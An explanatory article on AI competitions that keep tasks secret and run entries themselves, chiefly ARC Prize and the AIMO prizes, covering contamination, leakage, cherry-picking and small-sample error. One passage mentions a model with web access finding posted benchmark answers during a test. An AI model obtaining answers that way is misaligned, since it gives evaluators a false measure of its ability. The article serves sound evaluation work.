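# Live AI competitions with withheld tasks and organizer-run testing

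## What these competitions are and what problem they answer

Developers usually report an AI system's ability as a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known answers. Most benchmarks are public, and the developer often runs the test. In a smaller group of competitions, the organizer instead keeps the tasks secret until testing, runs the entries or supervises the runs, and sets the conditions beforehand. Examples include ARC Prize, a contest built on abstract puzzles and games; the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO), a prize series for openly published models; and First Proof, which sets research-level problems in mathematics. Several of these contests run on Kaggle, a Google-owned platform that has hosted machine learning competitions for more than a decade.

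These competitions respond to a weakness of published tests. A score can be too high because the model trained on the test, the developer tuned the model towards it, or the developer ran many versions and reported only the best. Inflated scores have consequences outside research. Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that AI labs promote new models with coding scores, and that companies use the same scores to decide which tools to buy.

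### How a published score becomes inflated

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four ways this happens. Developers who collect text from the web may pick up the benchmark's own files, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss its questions. Datasets for later training stages may contain questions modelled on the benchmark. Some developers also include the test on purpose. Paraphrases and translations count as contamination too, so searching the training data for a question's exact wording cannot rule it out.

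*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a controlled experiment on how much contamination can raise scores. The researchers trained one copy of a small model on 15,000 clean examples, and a second copy on 10,000 clean examples plus three repetitions of six complete benchmarks. The second copy averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, against 42.5% for the first. A third copy, trained on 1.2 million clean examples, reached 61.2%. In this experiment, contamination produced more than half the gain that came from training on far more clean data, and no one could tell from the scores alone which copy had trained on the benchmarks.

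Evidence from released models is harder to get because developers rarely publish their training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a method that does not require that data. The researchers gave four base models (models that have not yet had the final training for use as assistants) a few solved examples and a test question, and let them keep writing after the answer. Some then reproduced other questions from the same test word for word, with the reference answers, although none of that text was in the input. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. When the researchers marked every reproduced item as wrong, that model's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last among the four. This correction is harsh, since the model might have solved some of those items unaided. But the researchers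 counted only exact matches, so they missed any paraphrased test items in the training data.

The problem also affects the strongest models. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a test made of real software bugs, in August 2024 and stopped using it in February 2026. In *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, the company explained that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for at least some tasks.

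Contamination is one kind of leakage, which is any route by which information about the test reaches an entrant or model that should not have it. A model with web access can come across posted answers in its search results during the test, as Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes. Leakage can also result from simple mistakes. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) describes a Kaggle contest on detecting signals from extraterrestrial life in radio telescope data. The organizers had processed the files in order of the correct answer and forgotten to reset the timestamps, so entrants could read the answers off the file dates.

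A developer can tune a model towards a test without having a copy of it, by generating thousands of similar tasks or by training the model to produce whatever a particular grader rewards. One way to check for this is to alter familiar tasks slightly and see whether the score holds. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated such a check on 89 programming tasks with changed requirements or starting code. Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% on the originals to 68.0% on the altered versions, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. These figures suggest tuning but don't measure it cleanly, because some of the drop may have occurred because the altered tasks were harder.

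Selective reporting, or cherry-picking, can inflate scores even when the test questions have not leaked. Chatbot Arena is a public ranking in which users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let a few large companies test many unreleased versions in private and withdraw the scores they did not like. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. If all 27 had been equally good, the highest score would still have exceeded their true level by luck. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which also has models on the ranking, a conflict they disclose.

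### Three features of the format

A competition of the kind described here has three features:

- The organizer withholds the tasks from entrants and their models until test time.
- The organizer runs the entries, or at least supervises the runs.
- The organizer fixes the conditions in advance: hardware, time, permitted tools, number of attempts and scoring rule.

Withholding the tasks guards against contamination and the more direct kinds of tuning. Holding the competition live and having the organizer run the tests guard mainly against selective reporting, because an entrant cannot quietly discard a bad run that the organizer has recorded, or decide afterwards that the model should have had more time.

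Sculley and colleagues, most of them Kaggle staff, define an AI competition somewhat differently, as a task with an objective scoring function that independent teams attempt in parallel within a set period. They argue that competitions are the "gold standard" of evaluation. The parallel attempts matter to this argument because a task is new only the first time it is used, and if a thousand teams attempt it at the same time, it is new to all of them. They also propose, as a strict rule of thumb, that a test has leaked as soon as anyone posts it online or sends it over a network to a model.

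That rule creates a problem for closed models, which run only on their developers' servers, because nobody can test them without sending the questions there. Organizers who want to include closed models therefore either keep a separate semi-private set of tasks for them, and accept some risk that it will leak, or use tasks they will need only once.

Organizers also differ in how much they control. ARC Prize is among the strictest and specifies which machines entrants may use. For its 2026 contest on interactive games, it reserves a particular Nvidia graphics processor on Kaggle, and all sessions using it run with the internet disabled. In the previous year's contest, ARC Prize (2025) set a target of 85% on its private puzzles within Kaggle's compute cap (a limit on hardware, running time or money), so an entry that reached 85% with unlimited hardware would not have counted.

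The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence, a contest for school students, has looser rules for its AI model track (IOAI, 2026). Organizers release each set of tasks to companies when the matching student round starts and allow 50 submissions per problem. The companies must declare whether their models had internet access, search tools, several cooperating agents or prompts written by people. The tasks are as fresh as in a stricter contest, but readers of the results have to trust these declarations.

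Competitions of this kind are older than language models. In the CASP contests, held since 1994, researchers predict protein structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet made public. In 2005 the US defence research agency DARPA gave teams in its driverless vehicle race the desert route only shortly before the start.

### One entry in a Kaggle code competition

In Kaggle's older format, entrants download the test questions, work out answers on their own computers and upload them, so they can study the questions. *Snooping on the leaderboard*, part of Packt's handbook on Kaggle, describes code competitions, in which entrants receive only a few sample items and submit a program. Kaggle swaps in the real test when it runs the program on its own machines. Because those machines have no network access, the program cannot look anything up online, call a closed model or send the questions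 out.

For example, Natapong Nitarach's entry to the third AIMO contest, described in *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), was a program built around gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI (one whose parameters anyone can download). The contest allowed a single H100 graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. The compressed model took up about 75 gigabytes, so the compute cap largely determined which models an entrant could consider.

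Entrants could submit one program a day. Kaggle's server passed the problems to the submitted program one at a time, and the whole run had to finish within five hours. Nitarach set aside 15 minutes for start-up and delays, which left 342 seconds for each of 50 problems. For each problem, the program started eight attempts in parallel, each of which could write and run Python code. It stopped early if four attempts agreed, and otherwise took a weighted vote. If time had almost run out, it answered 0 so that every problem would have an answer.

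The entrant then sees a score on the public leaderboard, which Kaggle computes on one hidden part of the test, but the problems stay secret. According to the winning team's paper, *AIMO-2 Winning Solution* (2025), the organizers of the second AIMO contest published 10 of their 110 problems as a reference and divided the rest between the public and private leaderboards. NVIDIA's *Math Test?* describes how two members of the company's team submitted a model each evening and waited five hours for the result, and how colleagues in Europe and Armenia spent the next day modifying it.

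Each score leaks a little information about the hidden problems. With enough submissions, an entrant can end up with a program that suits those 50 problems in particular, or can resubmit the same program until it has a lucky run. Nitarach made 42 submissions, and 21 of them were the same unchanged program, with scores from 34 to 42. The limit on daily submissions slows this down, but the main safeguard is the private leaderboard, which sets the final ranking using a second hidden part of the test on which entrants have had no feedback.

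Before the deadline, entrants choose which of their submissions should count, and the number they can choose varies by contest. *Fake or Real* (2025) describes a Kaggle contest from the European Space Agency on spotting fake texts, in which entrants could submit three times a day and pick up to two final entries. The public leaderboard used 45% of the test data and the private one used the other 55%. Entrants have to choose without knowing their private scores. Hugging Face's *Understanding the leaderboard* describes the same design for the company's own contests, where the system computes both scores at once but shows only the public one until the end. DrivenData, another platform, instead automatically counts each entrant's submission with the best private score, according to the forum thread *Can participants select which submissions will be considered at the end*. This is more convenient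 for entrants, but it gives luck more influence on the result, because the best of many private scores may be high partly by chance.

Organizers usually award prize money based on private leaderboard scores. In the first AIMO contest, AIMO Prize used these scores to divide $253,952 among the top five teams, and reserved the larger remainder of the prize money for a team that solved at least 47 of 50 problems on both leaderboards. Winners also had to publish their code, method, data and model parameters. ARC Prize requires entrants to release their solutions before they receive official private scores. Outsiders can then inspect a winning program and run it on other problems, which they cannot do with most systems that companies announce.

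It is less clear how much the second leaderboard corrects for overfitting in practice. Sculley and colleagues cite an earlier study of Kaggle contests in which rankings on the public part of the test predicted rankings on the private part very well, even with thousands of teams competing. That finding is reassuring about overfitting in general, but it may carry over poorly to a test of 50 problems, where a few lucky answers can move an entry far up the table.

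### Four ways to withhold a task

The most direct method is to write new tasks and keep them secret. The AIMO organizers had an international team of mathematicians write new problems, and ARC Prize designs its own puzzles. The International Mathematical Olympiad, which some AI companies have entered alongside the students, sets six new problems each year. First Proof applies the method to research mathematics, and *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) describes its problems as previously unseen. The method suits almost any subject, but it takes a lot of expert labour, and a new problem may still resemble an old one. Secrecy also depends on everyone who handles the tasks. Sculley and colleagues recount that in one Kaggle contest on earthquake prediction, a research paper had already described the hidden test data, and a few teams found the paper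 and used it.

An organizer can instead collect the test data after the deadline. The Konwinski Prize, a contest in repairing real software, froze the submitted programs for three months and then tested them on problems that users of open-source projects had reported in the meantime, so no entrant could have trained on those reports. New data can still resemble old data, however, because people keep reporting similar bugs and writing similar texts. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier research on contamination that a recent publication date does not by itself show that a test set is clean.

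Organizers can also publish questions whose answers nobody yet knows, so that there is no answer key to steal. In CAFA 5, a Kaggle contest in biology, 1,625 teams predicted protein functions that no laboratory had determined. Organizers scored the predictions months later against newly published findings. Forecasting tournaments have the same structure. In the quarterly series that Metaculus began in 2024, for example, bots forecast real-world events. This method delays the results and gives organizers somewhat less control over the test, because they cannot know in advance how many of the questions will turn out to have a clear answer.

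In a game, the opponent creates the situations a model must handle. Kaggle Game Arena has models play each other at games such as chess. The rules and common openings are public, but the players' moves soon lead to positions that neither model has seen before, and the supply of such positions is practically endless. However, a win shows only that one model played better than the other, not how well either played.

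### The margin of error on a small test

Fresh tasks are expensive, so these competitions tend to use few of them, and a score on a few tasks is imprecise. The usual measure of this is the standard error. Suppose that a system solves a share *p* of *n* problems, and that the problems are a random sample from a large pool of similar ones. Each problem contributes either 1 or 0 to the total, with a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging over *n* independent problems divides that variance by *n*, and the square root gives

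standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

The winning entry in the second AIMO contest solved 34 of the 50 private problems. With *p* = 0.68 and *n* = 50, the standard error is 0.066, or about 3.3 problems. Within the usual two standard errors either way, the result is compatible with a long-run success rate of about 55% to 81% on problems of this type. Halving the standard error would take four times as many problems. The formula also assumes a single run of an entry chosen beforehand, so it is too favourable to a score picked as the highest of many.

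## ARC Prize and its hidden puzzles and games

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published a collection of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. He had proposed measuring general intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, rather than by how well it does any particular task. Such a test only works if nobody can prepare for the tasks, so each puzzle has its own rule, which the solver has to work out from a few examples. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded with Mike Knoop, released a harder set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025 and a set of small video games, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026.

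### How a grid puzzle works

An ARC puzzle contains a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three, and one or more test grids. Each pair shows a grid before and after the same kind of change. The solver must work out the change and apply it to each test grid. The puzzle files store each colour as a digit from 0 to 9. In the following invented example, 0 is the black background, 3 is green, 4 is yellow and 6 is magenta.

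```
first example         second example        test
3 0 0     3 3 3       0 0 0     0 0 0       0 0 0
0 0 0  →  0 0 0       0 0 0  →  0 0 0       0 0 4  →  ?
0 0 0     0 0 0       0 6 0     6 6 6       0 0 0
```

The first example fits several rules, such as painting the top row green, extending a coloured cell to the right, or filling the cell's whole row with its colour. In the second example, the bottom row turns magenta, which rules out painting the top row green. The colour also spreads to the left, which rules out extending the cell only to the right. Filling the whole row still fits, so the middle row of the test grid should turn yellow. A solver has two attempts at each test grid and gets credit only if every cell of an answer is right.

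Real puzzles use grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. Those in ARC-AGI-2 often require applying several rules in sequence, or depend on what a symbol means within that puzzle. All the puzzles rely on what Chollet calls core knowledge, which children acquire very early, such as the ideas of an object, inside and outside, and small numbers. They require no language or facts about the world.

People find the puzzles fairly easy. Two testers scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, according to ARC Prize. For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation recruited more than 400 people without training and kept only tasks that at least two had solved. A person typically takes about 30 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-1 task and about five minutes to solve an ARC-AGI-2 task. These tests show that ordinary people can solve each task, but not that an average person would solve all of them. Up to ten people attempted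 each ARC-AGI-2 task, so a task could qualify even if most of them failed.

### Public, semi-private and private sets

ARC Prize publishes some tasks so that developers can learn the format and train their systems. ARC Prize's report on its 2025 contest puts the number of ARC-AGI-2 training tasks at 400, while *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) puts it at 1,000. Another 120 public tasks let developers check their progress, but a high score on them is weak evidence because the answers are online.

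ARC-AGI-2 has two hidden sets of 120 tasks each. ARC Prize uses the semi-private set to test closed models and keeps the private set for contest entries, which run on isolated machines. A leak of the semi-private tasks would therefore not affect the final contest ranking. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) describes the same division in ARC-AGI-1 from 2024 on, with 100 tasks in each set.

According to Nguyen and Trinh, who entered the 2026 contest, Kaggle runs each entry on all 240 hidden tasks together. Scores on the semi-private tasks determine the public leaderboard, and scores on the private tasks determine the final ranking. ARC-AGI-1 lacked this separation for years, which weakened its private set.

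### The contests of 2020 to 2024

Kaggle hosted the first contest in 2020, which offered $20,000 in prizes and drew 913 teams. The winning program solved about 20% of the private tasks by brute force. It tried combinations of hand-written grid operations until one reproduced all the examples, then applied that combination to the test grid. Most good entries worked this way for the next three years, including those in two contests that the Swiss institute Lab42 organized in 2022 and 2023.

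The first contest under the ARC Prize name, in 2024, offered more than $1 million and drew 17,789 entries from 1,430 teams. ARC Prize (2024) reported that the best score rose from 33% to 55.5% during the contest. The team that scored 55.5% chose not to publish its solution, so first prize went to the ARChitects, who scored 53.5%.

The main advance was test-time training, in which a program continues to train its model during the test. For each hidden puzzle, the program sets aside one of the examples, makes altered copies of the others by rotating, reflecting or recolouring them, and trains the model to produce the output of the one it set aside. It then generates candidate answers for the test grid. The ARChitects' program ranked its candidates by the probability the model gave them across several rotated and reflected versions of the puzzle. This is not leakage, because the examples are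 part of the question.

By then, however, the private set had been used too often to be a reliable test. The contests from 2020 to 2024 all used the same 100 private tasks, and teams saw their scores on those tasks during each contest. Suppose a team adds a routine for completing symmetrical patterns and its score rises from 20 to 22. The team can infer that the hidden set probably contains a couple of puzzles of that kind, so it keeps the routine and tries similar ones. These small gains add up over thousands of submissions, and later teams can build on published programs that already include such routines. It is hard to tell how much this raised scores without running the same programs on new puzzles of equal difficulty.

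### The 2025 contest and its rules

ARC Prize moved the contest to the new ARC-AGI-2 tasks in 2025, and scores dropped sharply. Between March and November, 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries. NVARC, a team from NVIDIA, won with 24.03% on the private set, at a computing cost of about $0.20 per task. The ARChitects came second with 16.53% and MindsAI third with 12.64%. No team reached the 85% needed for the Grand Prize.

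The compute cap affected these results. An entry had 12 hours on four Nvidia L4 graphics processors with 24 gigabytes of memory each, or three minutes per hidden task. Nguyen and Trinh calculated that a newer open-weight model, Qwen3.8-27B, could generate about 62,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per test grid within the same limits. That was enough for one long attempt at each grid but not two, although the rules permit two answers.

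NVARC's entry used a small model with 4 billion parameters. The team trained it on many computer-generated puzzles, and it was trained further on each hidden puzzle during the test. The ARC Prize rules require teams to put their own code and methods in the public domain, or license them almost as freely, and to use only open-source components from others. Nguyen and Trinh could therefore train NVARC's published model further and change how it used the four processors. They raised its average semi-private score from 28.96% to 33.06%.

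Their repeated runs also indicate how much luck affects the scores. Scores from identical versions of the NVARC model had a standard deviation of 1.94 percentage points. NVARC's 7.5-point lead in 2025 is far too large for luck to explain, but fourth and fifth place, at 6.67% and 6.53%, could easily have swapped on another run. Both teams received $5,000, so their order did not affect the prizes.

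### When models have absorbed the public tasks

Replacing the tasks did not solve every problem. In its report on the 2025 contest, ARC Prize argues that a model can overfit to a test it has never seen if the hidden tasks are similar enough to public ones. Its evidence comes from a run of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC Prize gave the model grids of digits without mentioning ARC-AGI or colours, but the model's written reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses for those digits. The model had almost certainly learned this colour scheme in training.

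*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes how a developer could get further than this. The developer has a model invent and solve new puzzles in the ARC style, checks the answers automatically, and trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones. After enough rounds, the model may have practised on millions of puzzles, so most hidden tasks resemble something it already knows. ARC was designed to measure how well a model works things out during the test, and this model would have much less to work out. The foundation believes this has happened with frontier models on both sets of puzzles, though it cannot tell whether developers intended it.

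The colours alone do not establish that much. Chollet put the first puzzles online in 2019, and ARC Prize publishes training tasks so that people can train on them, so it is not surprising that a model recognizes the format. The episode is not evidence that any private task leaked. ARC Prize acknowledges that it cannot say how much the familiarity helped.

The Kaggle contest also allows practice on similar puzzles, and NVARC trained its model on 3.26 million samples. But more practice doesn't always help. Nguyen and Trinh found that further training on 1,920 real ARC tasks improved NVARC's model, but that adding any of their almost 96,000 computer-generated tasks brought no further gain. The model may have already learned most of what it could from such puzzles.

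ARC Prize concluded that hidden tasks should differ in kind from the public ones, and it designed ARC-AGI-3 accordingly.

### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

Each ARC-AGI-3 task is a turn-based game on a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. The player gets no instructions and must experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The available actions vary by game and can include five keys, an undo function and clicking on a cell. Nothing happens between turns, so quick reactions give no advantage. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine the mechanics the player has already discovered.

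ARC Prize set up its own studio to make the games. The designers avoided letters, numbers, familiar objects and conventions such as green meaning "go", along with anything that resembled an existing game. They considered two of their own games probably too similar if a single program could play both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. Automated checks removed any level after the tutorial that a player could win by pressing buttons at random.

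Ten members of the public then tried each game. A game qualified if at least two of them completed every level the first time they played it. The foundation published 25 games and kept 110 hidden, half in a semi-private set for testing closed models and half in a private set for the contest. The hidden games are deliberately harder, and many of their mechanics do not appear in the public games.

Completing a level is not enough for a good score, because the player also has to do so in few actions. The human baseline for a level comes from the people who completed it, ranked by how many actions they took. ARC Prize uses the person in the middle, such as the third best of five. If that person needed *h* actions and the AI system needed *a*, then

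level score = (*h*/*a*)²,

up to a maximum of 115%. A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline therefore gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1, the second a weight of 2 and so on, for a total of 15. Suppose that the human baselines for the first three levels are 10, 20 and 30 actions, and that an AI system needs 10, 40 and 60 before getting stuck on the fourth. Its level scores are 100%, 25% and 25%, and its score for the game is

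(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25)/15 = 15%.

If it had matched the human baseline on all three levels, it would have scored 40%. Another rule prevents a system from making up for unfinished levels by being very efficient on others. The overall score is the average over all games.

Quite different performances can earn the same overall score. A system would get 10% by playing a tenth of the games as efficiently as the human baseline and failing completely at the rest, or by finishing every game with about three times the baseline number of actions. Only moves made in the game count, so a system can reason at length, or write a simulation of the game and search it for a solution, without lowering its score. Because the baseline leaves out people who failed to complete the level, a score of 100% can be a higher standard than typical human play.

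### Public games and hidden games

ARC Prize excludes results on the public games from its official ranking. To demonstrate why, it released a program that scores 100% on all of them by replaying moves that people had made.

A subtler problem comes from the harness, the software around a model that shows it the game, stores its notes and carries out its moves. Researchers at Duke University built a harness while working with three of the public games. ARC Prize then tried it on public games the researchers had not seen. In a variant of one game, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. In another game, it scored 0% either way. A good harness can evidently raise scores a lot, but its results on a few games are weak evidence of how it will do on the next one.

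Developers have nevertheless reported very high scores on the public games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe a harness that has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens, and use it to plan. To reach 99%, they ran Claude Opus 4.8 on every game, reran those that scored below 80 with a second model, Fable 5, and kept the better result for each game. They chose this procedure beforehand and disclose it, but it still allowed a second attempt only on games with low scores. ARC Prize has not verified the result. As Zeng and colleagues note, the best verified score on the hidden semi-private games in July 2026 was 7.78%, by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The same model scored 13.33% on the public games.

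*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) provides the best direct comparison of public and hidden scores from the contest itself. Banwait's entry first converts each frame into a list of objects and their spatial relations, so that the model does not have to read thousands of separate cells. It averaged 59.4% in a single pass through the public games, but Kaggle scored it at 16.53% on the hidden ones, so the public result alone would have led anyone to expect far too much. Not all of this gap is overfitting, because the hidden games are harder, Banwait calculated the two figures somewhat differently, and the settings varied between runs. Time may also have mattered, since the public run took 8.2 hours for 25 games and the contest allows nine hours for a larger hidden set.

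### The 2026 contest

ARC Prize 2026 opened in March with $2 million in prizes and separate tracks for ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. In the ARC-AGI-3 track, each entry had nine hours on one Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 processor with 96 gigabytes of memory. To encourage teams to share their methods during the contest, ARC Prize added two milestone prizes for the best openly published entries, with deadlines on June 30 and September 30.

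ARC Prize awarded the June prize to three entries. The first-place entry, from the research company Tufa Labs, had an open-weight model write and run Python code to examine the board and choose its moves. When the model's context (the text it can take in at one time) filled up, the program deleted the oldest messages. The second-place entry, by a competitor called Reki, showed a model images of the board and had it return its next few moves. Md Boktiar Mahbub Murad's third-place entry worked similarly, with optional functions for comparing possible actions. Scores were still very low. Banwait gives 1.21% for Tufa Labs and 0.87% for Reki.

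Two of the winners found that their additions had not helped. Tufa Labs reported that the model played worse with hand-made tools than when it improvised, and Murad's best run had all the optional functions switched off. Murad also said that tests on the public games did not reliably predict leaderboard scores. It seems plausible that some of these additions worked on the public games but did not carry over, though neither team's comments confirm this or rule it out.

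The deadline was November 2, and ARC Prize announced the final results on December 4. Yi-Chia Chen, competing under the name Fields Model, won the ARC-AGI-2 track with 91.25% on the private set, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. Tufa Labs came second. Four teams passed 85%, so ARC Prize paid the Grand Prize for the first time. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56% on the private games, ahead of Fields Model. No one won that track's $700,000 Grand Prize. Across both tracks, 8,466 teams submitted 98,208 entries.

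Chen's score of 91.25% on 120 tasks is unlikely to be due to chance. The standard error is about 2.6 percentage points, which puts the score more than two standard errors above the 85% target. Chen also could not have tuned the program using feedback from the private tasks, because entrants received none.

Better open-weight models explain part of the progress, but far from all of it. Banwait's entry used Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and scored 16.53% on the hidden games. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that used the same model, processor and time limit and reached 75.56% on the public leaderboard. These agents test guesses about the rules by trying a few moves at a time. They save confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files, which remain available when older parts of the conversation no longer fit in the context. Frieder also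 compressed the model so that several agents could run at once, and used reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) to improve the weights for one of the entries. With so many changes, it is impossible to say which mattered most, and Frieder attributes the result to the combination.

The ARC-AGI-2 track has a similar spread. Nguyen and Trinh reached 56.67% on the semi-private set with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, and Frieder reached 87.22%. Another team trained a model with only 76 million parameters from scratch and scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard.

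This was the last year of the ARC-AGI-2 track. ARC Prize now regards that test as effectively saturated. It plans an early 2027 release for ARC-AGI-4, which will require systems to come up with new ideas.

### Contest entries and frontier models

ARC Prize also ranks commercial models, running the tests itself on the semi-private sets. These tests have no limit comparable to the contest's compute cap. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots each score against its cost, so readers can see how much computing a result required.

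Scores on the two rankings have not always risen together. In 2024, scores with and without the cap rose at a similar pace, even though the uncapped systems could use about a thousand times as much computing, until OpenAI's o3 pulled ahead that December. By the end of 2025, the contest winner had scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.20 a task, while ARC Prize had verified a score of 54% at $31 a task for Google's Gemini 3 Pro running in a harness from the company Poetiq. Without that harness, the model scored 31% at $0.81 a task. Contest entries have since far exceeded all of these scores.

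On ARC-AGI-3, frontier models started almost from zero. When the games came out in March 2026, the best verified score was 0.50%, for Claude Opus 4.6. The picture in December looked like this:

| System | Conditions | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| Tufa Labs (contest winner) | private games; one processor, nine hours, no network | 72.56% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | standard harness | 81.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | standard harness | 70.3% |
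| GPT-6.2 Astra | provider adapter | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | standard harness | 49.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | provider adapter | 97.5% |

The two harnesses differ mainly in what the model can remember. With ARC Prize's standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations to fit the model's context window. OpenAI had pointed out this difference in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), after GPT-5.6 Sol scored unexpectedly low. The standard harness is the same for every company's models, while the adapter is closer to how developers would use them.

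A run can cost less with the adapter than without it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, in an earlier version than the one in the table, scored 62.7% with the standard harness for about $26,000. With the adapter, it scored 99.9% for about $19,000, because it needed fewer moves and repeated less of its reasoning.

Tufa Labs' entry and GPT-6.2 Astra with the standard harness played different sets of hidden games, so their similar scores in the table don't show that they are about equally capable. More importantly, contest teams may spend months preparing a system for ARC-AGI-3 alone, training it on similar games and giving it whatever tools and strategies they like. *ARC-AGI-3* sets out the opposite aim for ARC Prize's ranking of commercial models, which is to measure how a general-purpose model copes with games that nobody has prepared it for. ARC Prize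 therefore gives these models only a short prompt saying that they are playing a game and should try to win. But it cannot check whether a company has trained its model on similar games, so this aim depends partly on the companies' restraint.

The contest instead measures what a specialized program can do with a fixed and fairly small amount of computing. That makes it a better guide to what people outside the large companies can reproduce on similar hardware. Nguyen and Trinh's work on Qwen3.8-27B gives an idea of how much the limits matter. ARC Prize had measured the model at 42.36% on ARC-AGI-2 without the 12-hour limit. Under the contest's limits, Nguyen and Trinh initially got 26.81%. They raised this to 44.03% by training the model on its own successful solutions, having it check its answers by writing programs, and making better use of the available time. Most of the gain came from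 changes in how they ran the model rather than from the additional training.

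## The AI Mathematical Olympiad prizes

The AIMO prizes use a similar format to test mathematics. XTX Markets, a London trading firm, launched the $10 million fund in November 2023. Half of the money is for a grand prize, which will go to the first publicly shared AI model to perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The rest is for Progress Prizes, a series of Kaggle contests that began with problems much easier than the IMO's. Fields medalists Timothy Gowers and Terence Tao sit on the advisory committee.

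### Problems and rules

Each Progress Prize uses two hidden sets of 50 problems, one for each leaderboard. Mathematicians write the problems for the contest, in ordinary mathematical English, on algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. Every answer is a whole number, so a computer can mark the entries. If the natural answer is something else, the authors convert it, as they did in this sample problem from the second contest:

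In triangle ABC, BC = 108, CA = 126 and AB = 39. Point X lies on side AC, and BX bisects the angle at B. Another point, Y, lies on the circle through A, B and X, at the same distance from C as X. The line XY meets BC at E. The answer required is the sum of the numerator and denominator of the length BE, which is 702/49, so the answer is 751.

Entrants may use only open-weight models, which at first had to be released before a cutoff date. During the second contest, the organizers began to approve newer models case by case, according to Rute (2024) in *2nd AIMO Progress Prize*, a discussion on a forum for users of the proof-checking language Lean. Winners must publish their work. Detailed reports from winning teams are a new requirement, according to the website of the AIMO Interpretability Challenge, a related competition.

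The grand prize will be marked more strictly than the first three Progress Prizes, which required only correct numerical answers. A model must write solutions that people can read, and a panel of experts will mark them as they would a student's.

### The first three Progress Prizes

Both the problems and the conditions changed from one contest to the next:

| | First (2024) | Second (2024–25) | Third (2025–26) |
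|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | US olympiad qualifying exams | national olympiads | up to the IMO |
| Range of answers | 0 to 999 | 0 to 999 | 0 to 99,999 |
| Graphics processors | one P100 or two T4s | four L4s | one H100 |
| Time limit | nine hours | five hours | five hours |
| Teams | 1,161 | over 2,200 | over 4,000 |
| Winning private score | 29/50 | 34/50 | below 47/50 |
| Prize for first place | $131,072 | $262,144 | about $270,000 |

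The winning scores therefore do not measure progress on a fixed scale. An entry that scored 29 in the first contest would probably have scored far lower in the second.

Team Numina, working with Hugging Face, won the first progress prize. Its members trained DeepSeekMath, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, to mix written reasoning with short Python programs. The model made 48 attempts at each test problem, and the team's program submitted the most common answer. In PR Newswire's *First AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize Won By Team Numina* (2024), the team's co-founder Yann Fleureau attributed much of the success to a collection of more than 800,000 competition problems with solutions, which the team then released.

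Luck also affected the ranking. According to Rute, one entrant reached the top five by submitting another competitor's published program unchanged, and then declined the prize.

**The second prize.** The organizers promised "AI hard" problems for the second contest, ones that brute-force calculation or guesswork would not solve. Forum members soon found an exception among the ten sample problems. In it, three airlines fly from an island every 100, 120 and 150 days, and the solver must find the longest gap between flights that must occur whatever the schedules. A program can try every combination of schedules. Tao estimated that this would take about seven million steps, which is easy for a computer. The other samples were harder to solve by brute force, and the best public score a few days after the opening was only 7 out of 50.

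Scores then jumped as companies released new models. After weeks at 10, the top public score reached 18 in late November 2024, shortly after the Chinese company Alibaba released QwQ-32B-Preview. It rose from 25 to 27 in January, after the organizers approved DeepSeek-R1. Rute wondered whether entrants would contribute anything beyond small adjustments to other people's models.

The winning team, from NVIDIA, trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B-Base on millions of solutions generated by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. This produced a smaller model that could reason in a similar way within the compute cap. As in the first contest, the program made several attempts at each problem and took the most common answer, but it stopped early once at least four attempts agreed.

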